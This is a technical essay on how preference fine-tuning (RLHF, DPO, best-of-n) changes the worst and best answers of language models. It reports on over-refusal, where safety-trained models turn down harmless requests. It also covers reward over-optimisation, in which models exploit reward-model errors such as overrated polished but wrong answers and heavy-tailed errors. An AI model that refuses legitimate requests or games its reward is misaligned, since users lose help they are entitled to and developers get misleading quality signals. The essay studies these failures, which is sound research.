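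$$D(t) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{t\,(\mu - \mu_t)}{f(Q(t))}$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality of all the reference model's answers, $\mu_t$ is the average of its worst share $t$ (the CVaR), and $f(Q(t))$ is the density of answers at that quantile. The numerator, divided by $\beta$, is the probability that moves from below the quantile to above it. Where answers are sparse, the quantile has to travel further to make room for that probability.

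### How the starting distribution matters

Suppose the quality $r$ of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying the density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizing gives a normal distribution with the same variance and mean $\mu + \sigma^2/\beta$, so every quantile rises by $\sigma^2/\beta$. With a standard deviation of one point and $\beta = 2$, the worst, typical and best answers all gain half a point. Less probability crosses the quantiles in the tails than in the middle, but answers are also sparser in the tails, and the two effects cancel exactly.

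A normal distribution is a reasonable first guess for the reward scores of a model's answers to a prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) assumes one for each prompt when estimating quantiles from 64 sampled answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) also uses the normal distribution as an example of typical rewards. If the scores were exactly normal, training with a perfect reward would improve the worst outputs no more than the rest.

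Now suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quantiles after training are

$$Q_{\text{after}}(t) = \beta \ln\big(1 + t\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big)$$

and the gains depend on the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty weight | Gain at 5 per cent quantile | Gain at median | Gain at 95 per cent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1/3$ | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

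At $\beta = 1/3$, the middle of the quality distribution gains more than either end, with the largest gain, 0.34, at about the 28 per cent quantile. The best answers can barely improve because quality cannot exceed 1. With the weaker penalty in the second row, most answers end up near that limit, so the lowest quantiles gain the most. The strength of the penalty can therefore determine whether the same starting model improves most in the middle or at the bottom.

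Some methods deliberately make the distribution of scores uniform. Matrenok and colleagues replace each score with its quantile among the reference model's answers, so that an answer better than 70 per cent of them scores 0.7. The new scores are uniformly distributed however the original ones were distributed. They describe $\beta$ values of 0.1 or less as the useful range, which corresponds to the second row of the table. In that row, the trained model's 5 per cent quantile equals the reference model's 70th percentile.

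The third case has only two kinds of answer. Say that 10 per cent of answers are failures and the rest are equally good, with a reward gap of $2\beta$ between the two kinds. Training makes each good answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to a failure, so the failure rate becomes

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 7.39} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 per cent. The 5 per cent quantile moves from a failure to a success, while the median and the 95 per cent quantile stay where they were. Because the top gained nothing, the bottom gains more on any scale that keeps the answers in order.

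If the model instead succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, the same reward gap raises its success rate to 45 per cent. The worst 55 per cent of answers are still failures, but successes replace failures between the 55 and 90 per cent quantiles. Training multiplies the odds of success by 7.4 in both cases, but it improves the lower tail only when the model was already mostly right.

Long tails have a similar effect on continuous scores. Suppose most answers score close to a ceiling and a few fall far below it, with shortfalls that follow an exponential distribution averaging one point. At $\beta = 2$, the 5 per cent quantile rises by 1 point and the 95 per cent quantile by only 0.02. If the distribution is mirrored, so that most answers score near a floor and a few are far better, the 5 per cent quantile rises by only 0.05 points and the 95 per cent quantile by 3.

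The shape can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts about helpfulness and plotted the scores against their ranks. Evenly spread scores would have formed a straight line, but for most prompts the points were well away from it, by a distance that varied with the prompt. The scores came from a reward model and may not match true quality, but they give no reason to expect the same shape for every prompt.

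How much a prompt improves also depends on how widely its answers vary in quality. If rewards are normally distributed, the gain is proportional to their variance, so a prompt whose answers vary twice as widely gains four times as much. A prompt with uniformly bad answers gains nothing, because training only reweights the answers to that prompt and none is better than the rest. With a reward gap of $2\beta$ between good and bad answers, ideal training would cut the failure rate of Model B, which fails at random, from 5 to 0.7 per cent. It would leave the rate for Model A, which always fails on the same prompts, at 5 per cent.

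### Best-of-n

The effect of best-of-n is easier to calculate. The best of $n$ answers falls below a threshold only if all $n$ do. If a share $u$ of the reference model's answers lies below the threshold, this happens with probability $u^n$. Setting $u^n = t$ gives

$$Q_{\text{after}}(t) = Q_{\text{before}}\big(t^{1/n}\big)$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the underlying distribution exactly, including for models with a limited number of possible answers.

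With best-of-4, the 5 per cent quantile rises to the original 47th percentile, because $0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47$. The median rises to the 84th percentile, and the 95 per cent quantile to the 98.7th. If quality is normally distributed, these are gains of 1.58, 1.00 and 0.59 standard deviations. RLHF gave equal gains from the same starting distribution, but best-of-4 improves the worst outputs more than twice as much as the best. In the two-outcome case, a 10 per cent failure rate falls to $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

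The reason is that best-of-n can promote a good answer only by a limited amount. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) points out that RLHF and best-of-n both reweight the reference model. RLHF uses the weight $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, while best-of-n gives an answer better than a share $u$ of the alternatives the weight $n u^{n-1}$. Best-of-4 can therefore make an answer at most four times as likely, however good it is. There is no such limit on how much it can demote a bad answer, because the weight approaches zero for the very worst ones.

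Balashankar and colleagues note that RLHF can also produce the best-of-n distribution if the reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank, $\log u$, since $e^{\log u/\beta} = u^{1/\beta}$. For best-of-4, the matching value is $\beta = 1/3$. On a logarithmic scale, the step from the 1st to the 10th percentile is as large as the step from the 10th to the 100th, so this reward penalizes answers near the bottom especially heavily.

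Repeated sampling can also imitate RLHF. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version of the method that picks one of the $n$ answers at random, with better answers more likely to be chosen. The paper proves that the method's output distribution approaches the exponential reweighting as $n$ grows, and that the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. So the tails depend more on how steeply the weights rise with quality than on whether a developer trains the model or selects from its samples.

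### Equal divergence, different tails

A method could appear to help the worst outputs more just because it changes the model more. Comparing methods at the same KL divergence rules this out. Best-of-4 has a divergence of $\ln 4 - 3/4 \approx 0.64$ when no single answer is likely. Beirami and colleagues show that this widely used formula is otherwise only an upper bound. The table sets two forms of RLHF to the same divergence and gives the gains in standard deviations for normally distributed quality. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the new model beats one from the reference model.

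| Method | Gain at 5 per cent quantile | Gain at median | Gain at 95 per cent quantile | Win rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reward is quality | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 79 |
| RLHF, reward is rank | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 80 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 80 |

The win rates are nearly identical, although the tails are very different. Gui and colleagues prove that RLHF on ranks achieves the highest possible win rate for a given divergence, and find that best-of-n always comes within one percentage point of it. RLHF on quality gives the highest average quality. A developer who compares models only by win rate could not tell that one method's gains were mostly at the bottom and another's were spread evenly.

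A developer can also choose a reward scale that favours one end of the quality range. Wang and colleagues replaced the score $r$ with $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer that is good enough. This function rises almost in a straight line below the reference score and flattens out above it. If two answers would beat the reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the raw score multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by about ten, while the transformed score raises them by only 1 per cent.

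The test used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the reference score for helpfulness set at the 85th percentile of scores for the SFT model's answers. At roughly the same KL divergence, the model trained on transformed scores gave fewer very low-scoring answers than the one trained on raw scores, but also fewer very high-scoring ones. The paper counts the drop in very high scores as a benefit because such scores may come from exploiting the reward model's errors. If the reward were perfect, that drop would mean losing excellent answers.

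Balashankar and colleagues transform an answer's rank $u$ into $e^{tu}$ if the parameter $t$ is positive, which emphasises the upper quantiles, or into $-e^{tu}$ if $t$ is negative, which emphasises the lower ones. In their simulations, $t = 10$ was nearly optimal for the best of four answers and $t = -10$ for the worst of four.

Even with a correct reward, whether the worst outputs improve most depends on the shape of the starting distribution, the strength of the penalty and how the method turns quality into weights. The prediction that they will is most secure for a model that is usually right and occasionally fails, much like the careless annotators Touvron and colleagues described. For a model that is usually mediocre and occasionally excellent, ordinary RLHF should improve the top more.

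### Answers the reference model never gives

Reweighting cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the reference model, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit in terms of the penalty, since a model that gives such an answer any probability has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

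In a real language model this limit is practical rather than absolute. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, explain, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer is possible unless a decoding rule forbids it. But an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will never turn up in training. (Whether training on checkable tasks finds new solutions in practice is an empirical question.)

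The formula can call for answers so good that the reference model would almost never produce them. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, $\beta = 0.1$ implies a gain of ten points. The ideal model's typical answer would then be ten standard deviations above the reference model's mean, a level the reference model reaches less than once in $10^{23}$ samples. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of $Z$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples in this case. The equal gain at every quantile therefore describes an optimum that a real training run with this setting must stop far short of.

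Shu and colleagues calculate how much is lost by training on a limited, fixed set of answers from the reference model. If the set covers only a share $s$ of the ideal model's probability, the best model confined to that set falls short of the optimum by $\beta \log(1/s)$, or $0.69\beta$ when the set covers half. More passes over the same answers cannot recover this loss. If correct answers have probability $p$, making them common takes on the order of $1/p$ samples.

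Drawing new samples as the model improves helps with this. Shu and colleagues describe a procedure that reweights the model, treats the result as the new reference model and repeats. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each round has a reward gap of $2\beta$. Its success rate rises to 0.7 per cent after one round, then to 5, 29 and 75 per cent, so successes become much easier to find in later samples. However, the penalty in each round applies only to movement from the latest reference model, so it no longer limits how far the model moves from the original.

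In the ideal formula, the factor by which training reduces a failure's probability depends on the failure's quality, not its rarity. In practice, if a training run never samples a one-in-a-million failure, the model gets no direct signal to avoid it. The failure can then become less likely only through what the model learns from similar answers.

### What actual training adds

The formula adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, but a real model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so removing bad answers to one can affect the answers to another. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens when a model is not flexible enough to represent the optimum. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum. If only the language model is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy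 that model can represent, while DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO can reach the optimum, but RLHF may miss it.

The two methods can also produce different results when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which quality depends on only a few of many possible features. A separate reward model can take advantage of this and learn from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs. Two developers who start from the same model and comparisons but use different methods could therefore get different weakest outputs, even though both methods aim at the same formula.

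DPO can also move probability to answers that nobody has compared. Its loss stays the same if the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fall by the same factor. Matrenok and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, warn that methods like DPO often lower both, and that the freed probability can go to answers unlike any in the training data. Some of those may be worse than the rejected answer. The ideal reweighting avoids this risk because it never raises a bad answer's probability relative to a better one's.

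Reinforcement learning also departs from the formula in how it treats equally good answers. Ideal training preserves the odds between them, so if a model starts a correct solution one way 60 per cent of the time and an equally good way 40 per cent of the time, that ratio should stay the same. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and finds that the updates favour the token that is already most likely. Rewarding successes has this effect, and so does penalising failures, because most of the probability taken from a penalised token goes to tokens that were already probable. The paper also observes this concentration in token probabilities tracked during training. It removes bad answers faster than the formula predicts when the model's most likely opening leads to a good answer. If that opening leads to a bad answer, training can suppress better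 alternatives before they have been sampled often enough to show that they are better.

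## Do reward models recognise bad answers better than they rank good ones?

Which outputs improve also depends on where the reward model makes mistakes. If it separates bad answers from good ones but scores good and excellent answers about the same, training removes the bad answers and leaves the ratio of good to excellent answers unchanged.

Suppose a reward model scores the worst fifth of a model's answers $2\beta$ below the rest and scores all the others alike. Ideal RLHF then cuts the share of bad answers from 20 to 3.3 per cent. The 5 per cent quantile rises to the original 21st percentile, while the 95 per cent quantile only reaches the 96th. If quality is normally distributed, the gains are 0.85 and 0.09 standard deviations. A perfect reward would raise both ends equally, so the bottom gains more only because the reward model gives all the better answers the same score.

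The example assumes that a reward model gives equal scores to answers it cannot rank. A reward model that confidently puts good answers above excellent ones, or scores some bad answers as excellent, has different effects.

### Clear pairs and close pairs

Meta's annotators recorded how much better their preferred answer was, so Touvron and colleagues could test their reward models separately on clear and close choices. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the annotators, using test data of that model's type.

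| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Touvron and colleagues think accuracy on the clear pairs matters most for improving the chat model. They also trained the reward model for this by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss. The margin was larger for clearer preferences, which pushed the scores of very different answers further apart.

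Some of the decline in accuracy down the table is unavoidable. If people split 55 to 45 over a pair, no reward model can match their individual choices more than 55 per cent of the time. Meta's annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs, so 54.7 per cent may be near the highest accuracy possible.

The table also sorts pairs by how much the two answers differ in quality, not by how good they are. Two terrible answers can differ only slightly, while an adequate answer can differ greatly from a brilliant one. If quality is normally distributed, very good answers differ from typical ones as much as very bad answers do, so a reward model that detects only large differences would detect both equally well. For Meta's figures to suggest that reward models recognise bad answers better than they rank good ones, most large differences must involve a bad answer, as they would for a model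 that usually answers well and occasionally fails.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) comes closer to sorting answers by quality. It reports that reward models' accuracy falls when the test includes only pairs in which both answers score above a threshold, and falls further as the threshold rises. It gives three reasons: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contains few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

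The third reason is again how close the two answers are, which would also lower accuracy on pairs in which both answers score badly. More data can address the second reason. Anthropic updated its reward models about once a week with comparisons of its latest models' answers, which added many more high-quality examples.

Anthropic's team also tested whether the difference between two answers' scores predicted how often people would agree with the reward model. For a model trained only on helpfulness, it predicted this very well. A reward model with this property gives nearly equal scores to answers it cannot tell apart, so training barely favours either one. But the team found that higher scores were less reliable. In a footnote, it suggested that penalising bad behaviour more strongly than the raw score does might improve a model's worst outputs.

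### Why errors among the best answers may matter more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model most needs to be accurate about the best answers, which is nearly the opposite of Meta's conclusion. They study rubric rewards, in which one language model writes a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and another checks each answer against the list. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

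They compared these rewards with the verdicts of a judge, GPT-4.1, on 1,000 prompts. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 66.2 per cent of low-quality pairs and 40.3 per cent of high-quality ones. The second figure is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the test counted ties as errors. If a quarter of the high-quality pairs were tied, for example, the rubrics would have been right on 54 per cent of the rest. The low-quality pairs came from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and the high-quality pairs from its fully trained counterpart, Qwen3-8B. The two sets may therefore differ in how close the two answers in each pair are, as well as in quality.

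The argument for the importance of the top starts from the ideal RLHF solution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that errors only shuffle the scores among the answers. The KL divergence is then the same for every shuffle, and the trained model's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$. The exponential weight makes errors at high scores count far more than errors at low ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top fifth of answers by score supplies 86 per cent of the trained model's output, and the bottom fifth supplies 0.03 per cent.

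The next table applies the formula to a reward model that ranks one fifth of the answers in reverse order and the rest correctly. The figures are average quality out of 100, and the average before training is 50.

| Penalty weight | All ranked correctly | Worst fifth reversed | Best fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1/3$ | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 90.0 | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 |

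Reversing the worst fifth makes almost no difference. Reversing the best fifth does little harm under a strong penalty but a lot under a weak one, where further optimisation lowers the average.

Reversing the ranking of the best fifth of answers, with $\beta = 0.1$, lowers the median from 93 to 85. The 5 per cent quantile, which measures the weakest outputs, stays at 70 because the misranked answers are all still good. Meta's view is therefore compatible with the claim in *Chasing the Tail*. A reward model has to recognise bad answers to remove them, but a high average after heavy optimisation also requires it to rank the best answers correctly.

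To reduce errors in scoring the best answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 compare the two highest-scoring answers in a pool written by other models and add what distinguishes them to the rubric. They then score the pool again and repeat the process. For one medical prompt with two tied answers, the new criterion was whether the answer said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

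Four rounds of refining the rubrics on answers from a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised agreement from 40.3 to 49.2 per cent on high-quality pairs and from 66.2 to 68.9 per cent on low-quality pairs. On health questions, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to Qwen3-8B's on 31.4 per cent of prompts, up from 21.7 per cent. With the initial rubrics, the model's performance peaked early in training and then declined. Rubrics refined over several rounds on varied answers delayed the decline.

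Those refinements improved accuracy at both ends, so comparing single rounds is more informative. One round with a pair from the strong model improved the rubrics more on high-quality pairs, while one round with a pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, improved them more on low-quality pairs. Training with the rubrics from the strong-model round gave win rates 0.3 to 4.1 points higher across the four sets of prompts. This supports the claim about average performance but doesn't show what happened to the worst answers.

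### Optimisation selects overrated answers

Regression to the mean makes high scores misleading even when the errors are random. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Among answers that score two points above average, true quality is on average only one point above. A method that selects answers with high scores will therefore select overrated ones, although these are still better than average.

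Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the search goes much further. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call reward over-optimisation.

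With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and so a later and higher peak.

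Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

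The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. But an imperfect reward does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a model still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n keeps working.

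The effect on the weakest outputs depends on whether any of the overrated answers are bad. Gans gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49 per cent each, and people find them acceptable 90 and 60 per cent of the time. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and people find it acceptable only 40 per cent of the time, but a misleading feature gives it the highest reward, 0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48 for the others.

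Ideal RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.82, mainly by favouring the best answer over the middling one. But it also doubles the share of the worst answer to about 4 per cent, so the average over the worst twentieth of outputs falls from 0.52 to 0.45. At $\beta = 0.005$, the worst answer makes up 69 per cent of outputs and average acceptability across all outputs falls to 0.55.

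Developers can slow over-optimisation by collecting new comparisons as the model changes and retraining the reward model on them, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

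### When a KL penalty cannot contain the errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty protects against a reward model's errors depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, where very large errors are rare but not negligible.

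Suppose one answer in 100 million is overrated by 10,000 points. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise answers as before, gains 100 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.13 from the original model. If errors of that size instead had a probability of $e^{-10{,}000}$, as in an exponential distribution, the same gain would require a divergence of about 100.

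When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the optimal model's true quality arbitrarily high. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a less technical account of the result, adds that the errors must also be independent of quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the heavy-tailed case is more of a concern for future reward models than for existing ones.

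Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

which penalises a large increase in any answer's probability much more heavily. In the example above, the divergence with $\alpha = 2$ is 9.2 instead of 0.13.

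When the limit on this divergence is binding, the best model multiplies an answer's probability by an amount proportional to $(r - t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ if its reward $r$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and by zero otherwise. In theory, this weighting removes the lowest-scoring answers completely and favours extreme scores less steeply than the exponential weight does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues had to create heavy tails for their main experiment because common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on reward scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the original sign and order, and used a stronger reward model as the judge. The judge's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. They saw a similar contrast when a model learned to produce token strings that exploited weaknesses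 in a reward model, although the judge there was also a reward model, not a person.

### Bad answers that look good

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies how often current reward models give their highest scores to wrong answers. Best-of-n is a demanding test of this, because with $n = 64$ the chosen answer comes from the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time. The paper proves that best-of-n can get worse as $n$ grows only if, in some part of the score range, expected quality falls as the score rises.

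If answer quality has an upper limit and the reward model's errors are independent of quality, best-of-n sampling keeps improving as n grows when the errors are normally distributed, but eventually does no better than choosing at random when they are heavy-tailed.

A reward model can score good answers above bad ones most of the time and still give nearly all of its highest scores to bad answers. This can happen when the scores of bad answers vary more than those of good ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and the scores in each group are normally distributed. Good answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A good answer then outscores a bad one 67 per cent of the time, but over 99 per cent of the answers scoring above 5 are bad.

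In a test on real models, Gui, Shao and colleagues took 32 answers to each prompt from four language models and scored them with 13 reward models. The five tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. In 59 of them, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six all involved a set of Python programming problems. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a success rate 17 percentage points lower than choosing one at random.

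The six reward models judged these programs poorly overall, not just among the highest-scored ones. They ranked a correct program above an incorrect one between 39 and 54 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Low accuracy over all pairs predicted the failures about as well as a measure based only on the top scores. The 59 better results also cover only choices among up to 32 answers.

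The wrong programs that the reward models scored highest looked more polished than the other wrong programs. They were about 13 per cent longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the required function, document it and come with an explanation outside the code, but they were less likely to include examples or checks. These are correlations, so they do not establish which features raised the scores.

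Anthropic's reward model made a similar mistake with prose. When a user asked how a US presidential election works, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation that gave the wrong number of electors to an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written the explanation, so it was unlike the model-written answers the reward model had learned from. On a separate set of chatbot conversations, the same kind of reward model gave harmful replies significantly lower scores than harmless ones. This kind of reward model could recognise obvious faults but missed a well-presented factual error, as human raters sometimes do.

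Standard tests can miss this weakness. According to *RightDiff* (2026), the benchmark RewardBench rarely exposes it, while RM-Bench combines inserted errors with changes in style, so a reward model does well only if its scores depend more on substance than on style.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a bad answer whose reward is above the model's current average but below that of the best answer. Reinforcement learning makes this bad answer more common at first, because it raises the probability of answers that score above average. Progress can then stall around the bad answer for a long time before the model moves on to the best one.

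## What happens to the worst and best answers in open-ended tasks?

No program can check whether advice, an essay or a story is good, so most studies of open-ended answers use other models as judges. These studies fairly consistently find fewer bad answers after fine-tuning. The evidence on the best answers is thinner, and many studies do not separate the effects of preference fine-tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

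### Unsafe answers

Touvron and colleagues call safety a long-tail problem because a small number of very specific cases cause the difficulty. To see how training affected those cases, they compared two intermediate versions of Llama 2's chat model. Both had gone through RLHF, but only one had been trained on adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke unsafe answers. Meta's safety reward model scored both versions' answers to a set of test prompts on a scale from 0 to 1.

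The version trained on adversarial prompts scored higher overall, and fewer of its answers scored near zero. A plot of scores before and after this training showed a clear cluster of answers that went from very low to high. Helpfulness scores on a separate test set stayed about the same.

This comparison shows the effect of adding adversarial prompts to RLHF, so it doesn't tell us how RLHF changes an SFT model. Low-scoring answers also have more room to improve, since an answer that already scores 0.95 can gain only 0.05.

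Scores near zero also miss many unsafe answers. During RLHF, Meta's team used a score of 0.15 as its threshold for filtering out unsafe answers. On its test data, 89 per cent of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of all unsafe answers fell below it. A model could therefore stop producing answers that score near zero and still give many unsafe ones.

Touvron and colleagues also trained six versions of the model on 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of about 100,000 safety examples, always with the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the lowest scores gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness stayed the same.

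The paper introduces this as a test of safety data in the RLHF stage, but the procedure it describes is SFT. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs (passes through the data). If that description is right, imitating good examples was enough to make the worst answers rarer, which weakens the case that the improvement depends on learning from comparisons.

The largest improvement is in toxicity. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 24.60 per cent for the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model to 0.01 per cent for the chat model. The test only measures whether an output is toxic, so the whole gain came from outputs that would have failed. But the comparison covers all of the fine-tuning, including SFT. Touvron and colleagues say that the model quickly learned to write detailed, safe answers from a few thousand SFT examples, so RLHF may account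 for only part of the drop.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training also produced a new kind of bad answer, the false refusal, in which a model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. Touvron and colleagues built a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the models trained with different amounts of safety data. The model trained with all the safety data falsely refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts.

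The false refusal rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that the team had written to sound dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Words that often appear in unsafe text, such as "bomb", sometimes triggered a refusal. On both sets of prompts, more safety data led to more false refusals.

A failure that affects one answer in 2,000 cannot move the 5 per cent quantile and hardly changes the average, so the steady helpfulness scores do not rule it out. False refusals are also concentrated on certain subjects, so someone who writes about the history of warfare may run into them often while most users never see one.

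### A gain that chance could partly explain

Touvron and colleagues at Meta also used context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the model's answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. They also compared the safety scores of answers written with and without the instruction. Answers that scored low without it improved a lot with it, while some that scored high got worse.

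Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if the instruction did nothing. The team could have measured the regression by drawing a second set of answers without the instruction.

Chance does not explain all of the changes, because the instruction raised the whole distribution of scores, and an instruction tailored to the type of risk raised it further. Good answers may also have gotten worse for a reason other than chance, since the paper describes answers that became vague because the model focused on generic concerns.

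To limit the damage, the team kept the new answer only when it scored higher than the original. This is close to best-of-2, which improves scores even if the instruction has no effect. If both scores came from the same normal distribution, keeping the higher one would raise the 5 per cent quantile by 0.88 standard deviations and the 95 per cent quantile by 0.31. Some of the benefit for weak answers may therefore come from the selection rule.

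### Less variety, or just fewer mistakes?

A model's answers can become more alike because it has stopped making mistakes or because it repeats the same good answer. Early studies of variety did not distinguish between these two causes.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, but contradicted one another about as often. The RLHF model's summaries were also rated better than human-written ones more often than the SFT model's were, with GPT-4 used in place of human judges.

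The experiment separated the effects of SFT from those of RLHF, but it measured average quality and average similarity, so it cannot show whether the best or the worst answers changed. Raising the KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although in theory a heavier penalty should preserve more of the SFT model's variety.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only when the answers are also good. In one part of the study, they took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the task itself, leaving a description of the input, an example and the first line of a function. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt and could write any program that accepted such input.

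A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results, however different their code looked. The score for a set of programs is the average over all pairs of

$$d(g,g') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both are invalid, or both are valid and do the same thing} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

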